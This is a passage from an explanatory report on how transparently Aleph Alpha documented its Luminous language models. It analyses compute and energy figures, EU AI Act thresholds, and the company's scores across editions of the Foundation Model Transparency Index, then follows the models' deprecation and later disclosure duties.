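The range for luminous-extended assumes that it trained on more tokens than luminous-base and fewer than luminous-supreme. At 93 MWh, luminous-extended is similar in efficiency to other companies' models. So is luminous-supreme at 266 MWh, but at 93 MWh it would have been about three times as efficient as they were. The card is almost certainly right, and someone probably copied the wrong entry into the transparency report. The comparison also suggests that 5.0 × 10²³ overstates the number of useful operations.

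Another company, Writer, had a similar problem. It reported running 1,024 chips for 74 days, which is 1.8 million GPU hours, but gave the total as 910,000 in the same answer. Bommasani and colleagues printed both numbers. They scored whether a developer had disclosed a figure, not whether it was correct.

For luminous-supreme, the uncertainty about operations has little practical effect under EU law. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the EU's AI Office treats a language model as "general-purpose", with the duties that follow, if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. All three counts for luminous-supreme fall between these thresholds. The range for luminous-extended, 0.7 to 1.1 × 10²³ operations, includes the lower threshold, so the exact number of training tokens could decide whether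 the model counts as general-purpose.

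## The Foundation Model Transparency Index of May 2024 and what followed

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scores developers on how much they disclose about one of their models. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 32 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 33 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards; and 35 "downstream" indicators cover how the developer releases the model and how people use it.

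A single indicator can be quite easy to satisfy. For the indicator on training data size, Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the scored report for that company's Jurassic-2 model, gives the answer "A corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens", which earned the point. The size only had to be given to one significant figure, and the company did not have to name any texts in the corpus. Other indicators cover sources, licences and copyright.

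For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information on ten companies, none of them based in the EU. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) describes the new procedure used for the second edition. In the winter of 2023–24, the researchers wrote to the leadership of 19 companies, and 14 developers submitted a report answering each indicator. The researchers scored the reports in March. In April, the developers could contest their scores by email and in video calls, and add information they had never published. A company that had lost a point could therefore find out what was missing and supply it before publication in May.

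Aleph Alpha entered luminous-supreme and scored 75 points, tying with AI21 Labs for second place behind StarCoder's developers, who scored 85. The average was 58. Mistral, a French company and the only other EU entrant, scored 55 for Mistral 7B. Andrulis himself is among the four Aleph Alpha employees whom the researchers thank for taking part, which suggests that the company took the exercise seriously.

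Small differences between scores mean little. Two researchers scored each of the 1,400 answers separately and disagreed on 206, about 15 per developer, before settling the differences by discussion. About half of such yes-or-no scores would match by chance, and correcting for that gives a kappa of roughly 0.7, close to the 0.74 of the June 2023 assessment. But Aleph Alpha's 20-point lead over Mistral is too large to be explained by grading disagreements.

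### Where Luminous won and lost points

Adding up the rows of Aleph Alpha's transparency report gives this breakdown:

| Domain | Luminous | Share of points | Average share, all 14 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 21 of 32 | 66% | 46% |
| Model | 25 of 33 | 76% | 61% |
| Downstream | 29 of 35 | 83% | 65% |
| Total | 75 of 100 | 75% | 58% |

StarCoder's developers, the top scorers, earned all 32 upstream points, which cover disclosure about how a model is made. They earned 53 points on the rest of the index, one fewer than Aleph Alpha, so Aleph Alpha's lower total came entirely from its upstream score.

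Bommasani and colleagues contradict this breakdown in one sentence, which names Aleph Alpha, IBM and StarCoder's developers as the only three with six or more of the ten points for data. Aleph Alpha's own report shows only four. The report is almost certainly right, because its rows add up to the published total of 75. The sentence also omits AI21 Labs, which must have had at least six, since its share of the data points rose by 60 percentage points between the two editions. "Aleph Alpha" is probably a mistake for "AI21 Labs".

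Aleph Alpha lost six points on data, including those for sources and licences, and two more for giving outsiders no access to the data. These were eight of the eleven points it lost upstream. Few rivals did better on these points, and only StarCoder's developers earned the two for access.

Among the model indicators, Aleph Alpha lost points mainly on those covering the evaluation of harms before release and evidence that mitigations work. This fits with the model card's two-example table, and the pattern was common among developers. Twelve of the 14 developers described their models' risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five had evaluated unintentional harms such as bias, and only four had evaluated deliberate misuse. Measuring a risk is harder than describing it because it requires a test set, staff time and a willingness to publish a bad result.

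Aleph Alpha lost most of its downstream points on impact, which covers who uses the model, where and with what effect. No developer earned a point for affected market sectors, affected individuals, usage reports or geographic statistics. Aleph Alpha would have found these especially hard to report because it did not log prompts. Some customers ran the model on their own premises, and their use would have been even harder to track.

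Ten of the 25 lost points were for indicators that either nobody or only StarCoder's developers satisfied. The other 15 were achievable, since at least one other company, and usually several, had earned each of them.

### Points for admitting an absence

A developer can earn a point by stating that it does not do something. Aleph Alpha earned one point each for stating that it had not filtered its training data for harmful content, that nobody could detect Luminous's outputs as machine-generated, and that it had no policy on how the model should behave.

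This is a reasonable way to measure transparency, because a customer who knows that there is no filter can add one instead of having to guess from documentation that doesn't mention filters. The rule also explains why OpenAI's score rose by exactly one point between the editions. Its only new disclosure was that it had taken down a classifier for machine-generated text because it was inaccurate, and that it could not detect GPT-4's output.

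The researchers applied the rule just as strictly to omissions. A developer that left something out because it seemed obvious, such as who owned the computers, got no point for it. Several developers of downloadable models lost points on mitigations because they did not say that they had applied none.

But the score can't serve as a measure of safety. If Aleph Alpha had built a good filter for harmful text and described it, it would have received the same single point that it got for disclosing that it had no filter. The total combines safeguards with admissions that there are none, so a buyer who wants to know how much protection comes with the model has to read the answers.

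### How much was new

About 36 of Aleph Alpha's 75 points came from answers marked as new disclosures. This is consistent with Bommasani and colleagues, who put the share at roughly half for Aleph Alpha, AI21 Labs and Writer. The average developer gained 14.2 points from new disclosures.

Without the new disclosures, Aleph Alpha would have scored about 39 points, compared with an average of just under 44 for all 14 developers on the same basis. Luminous was therefore documented slightly worse than its competitors' models before the process began, but the company overtook most of them within a few months. The comparison is a little unfair to Aleph Alpha, because eight of the 14 developers had already been through the first edition, which gave them a reason to improve their documentation.

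The score of 39 better reflects what a customer could have read in 2023. Even that may be too high, because the company's staff knew where to look in their own documentation, unlike an ordinary customer.

The new answers are still useful. Some were easy for the company to give, such as confirming that it had no behaviour policy, but others gave outsiders facts they could not have obtained any other way, such as who had worked on the data. Bommasani and colleagues report that some developers took part because their customers had asked about transparency. Public offices, which were among Aleph Alpha's main customers, can require such disclosures in their contracts.

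### Why 5 of 48 and 75 of 100 are not comparable

The two Stanford results, eleven months apart, were 10% and 75%. Some of the rise is real, but the two tests differ too much for the percentages to measure it.

In June 2023 the graders used public information and applied twelve requirements from a draft law. A company could lose four points on a single requirement, such as describing its copyrighted data. In the index, copyright status is one of a hundred indicators, and many points are for basic facts that the June rubric did not cover. Aleph Alpha also wrote its own answers for the index and could contest its scores.

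The June rubric and the index awarded points for different things. Under the rubric, a provider earned points on machine-generated content by telling users that a machine had written the text, or by having some mechanism to identify it elsewhere. Admitting that nobody could detect the output would have earned nothing under the rubric, but it earned a point in the index.

Applying the June 2023 rubric to both the earlier and later documentation gives a fairer comparison. That rubric has four points for compute and four for energy. Aleph Alpha's later documentation would earn about seven of these eight points, more than the company's total for all twelve requirements in June 2023. What it had published by then could have earned at most one or two of those seven points, so most of the gain on these two requirements reflects new information.

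The same exercise would produce a much smaller gain on copyright, because the later card still does not identify which texts were protected or licensed.

### How much weight the score can bear

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they usually rounded up when an answer deserved half a point and gave developers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. They also warn that companies can aim for points without sharing much that is useful. An index of separate yes-or-no items is vulnerable to this because a company can meet the easy items and skip the harder ones. Aleph Alpha's results partly fit that description, with full answers on policies and very little on tested harms. But the company also published energy and compute figures that many larger companies kept secret.

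Because the researchers did not check answers for accuracy, luminous-supreme could earn a point for an energy figure that almost certainly belonged to luminous-extended.

Each company also chose which model to submit, so it could have picked its best-documented one. This choice matters less for Aleph Alpha than for most, since luminous-supreme was its largest Luminous model and shared a model card with the others.

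The index may also disadvantage companies that sell to other businesses, since they may document their models only for customers. Several companies asked the researchers to mark some indicators as not applicable, but the researchers refused because their scoring had no such option. This could have lowered Aleph Alpha's score, but the effect can't have been very large, because two of the three top scorers, Aleph Alpha and AI21 Labs, sold access to closed models.

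Dingemanse raises a different objection on behalf of the European Open Source AI Index. The group had considered adding Luminous to its list after Aleph Alpha described itself, in a funding round, as committed to "sharing innovation through open source". It found a good deal of documentation on the company's website but could not find the model, which Stanford had placed near the top of its ranking.

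This is a fair criticism of the company's slogan, because a closed model that customers rent is not open source, however well its maker documents it. It is weaker as a criticism of the index, since the researchers classed Luminous as closed and never claimed to measure openness. Dingemanse also presumes that they relied on the same website documentation, but almost half the points came from new answers.

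Still, the objection points to a real gap. Bommasani and colleagues concede that they can't verify which model a company's API runs. If a model's weights (the file of trained parameters) can be downloaded, anyone can check the number of parameters, repeat a benchmark or look for bias. Most outsiders could test only what Luminous returned through the API and had to trust Aleph Alpha about the rest.

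### The end of Luminous

In August 2024, three months after Luminous scored well in the index, Aleph Alpha launched a software suite called PhariaAI and two new models. In the announcement, the company referred to "its former Luminous model family", and it later filed the model card under the heading "Deprecated Luminous".

Aleph Alpha had promised not to withdraw old versions of its models, and the new heading does not prove that it broke this promise. In software, "deprecated" normally means that a product still works but its maker advises against building anything new on it. A customer with a copy of Luminous on its own servers could also have kept running it. But a city that had built a service on Luminous would need to know how long it would get support and security fixes, and it could not learn that from a promise to keep old versions available.

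The new models, Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control and Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control-aligned, had seven billion parameters each, a tenth as many as luminous-supreme. Both were tuned, and the second had additional training for safer behaviour. This was a change from delivering raw base models and leaving alignment to the customer. Having both versions also lets users run the before-and-after test that the Luminous card lacked.

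Outsiders could run that test because Aleph Alpha let people download the weights for research and education. The licence excluded ordinary commercial use, so Pharia was not open source in the usual sense either. But access to the weights is more useful for checking a company's claims than a longer model card. Andrulis promised that with PhariaAI "every aspect of development and deployment is transparent, auditable". Outsiders can use the weights to audit how the model behaves, but not to find out what texts it was trained on.

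### The index without Aleph Alpha

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition, published in December 2025, does not include Aleph Alpha among its 13 companies. It mentions Aleph Alpha as an example of a developer that had dramatically changed its business model. Mistral was therefore the only EU company left in the ranking.

The average score fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures come from different tests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had added new indicators and made several others stricter. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

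Mistral's score dropped by 37 points, to 18. It had not prepared a report this time, so the researchers collected the information themselves. AI21 Labs, which had tied with Aleph Alpha, fell from 75 to 66 and no longer disclosed its training compute, energy use or emissions.

Luminous's score of 75 would not carry over to the new test. The researchers now ask for the five largest sources of each kind of training data, while the Luminous card names only a few datasets. They also added an indicator on whether test questions had leaked into the training data, and no company satisfied it. Aleph Alpha might still have done fairly well, because the top three places went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which, like Aleph Alpha, sell mainly to businesses. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition.

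### What the law now requires

Aleph Alpha could leave any row blank when it answered the index, but the AI Act now makes some disclosure mandatory. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For models already on the market by then, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

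Aleph Alpha signed the EU's code of practice for such models in 2025. Following this voluntary code is one way for a provider to show that it meets its duties. The code includes a standard documentation form that covers much of what was in the Luminous card, such as the model's size, training process and energy use. But the provider gives this information to the AI Office or to its customers, and does not have to publish it. A company can therefore comply with the law and still score badly on the index, where only public information counts. The public may learn less about the energy use of a new model than it did about that of Luminous.

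Training data is the exception, because the summary has to be public. The European Commission's template requires providers to name large public datasets and list the web domains from which they collected the most text, so a large newspaper can at least look for its own domain. Aleph Alpha published a summary for Kolibri, the model it released in October 2026. It had no such duty when it wrote the Luminous card, which gives web crawls as 71% of the data but has no comparable list of sites.
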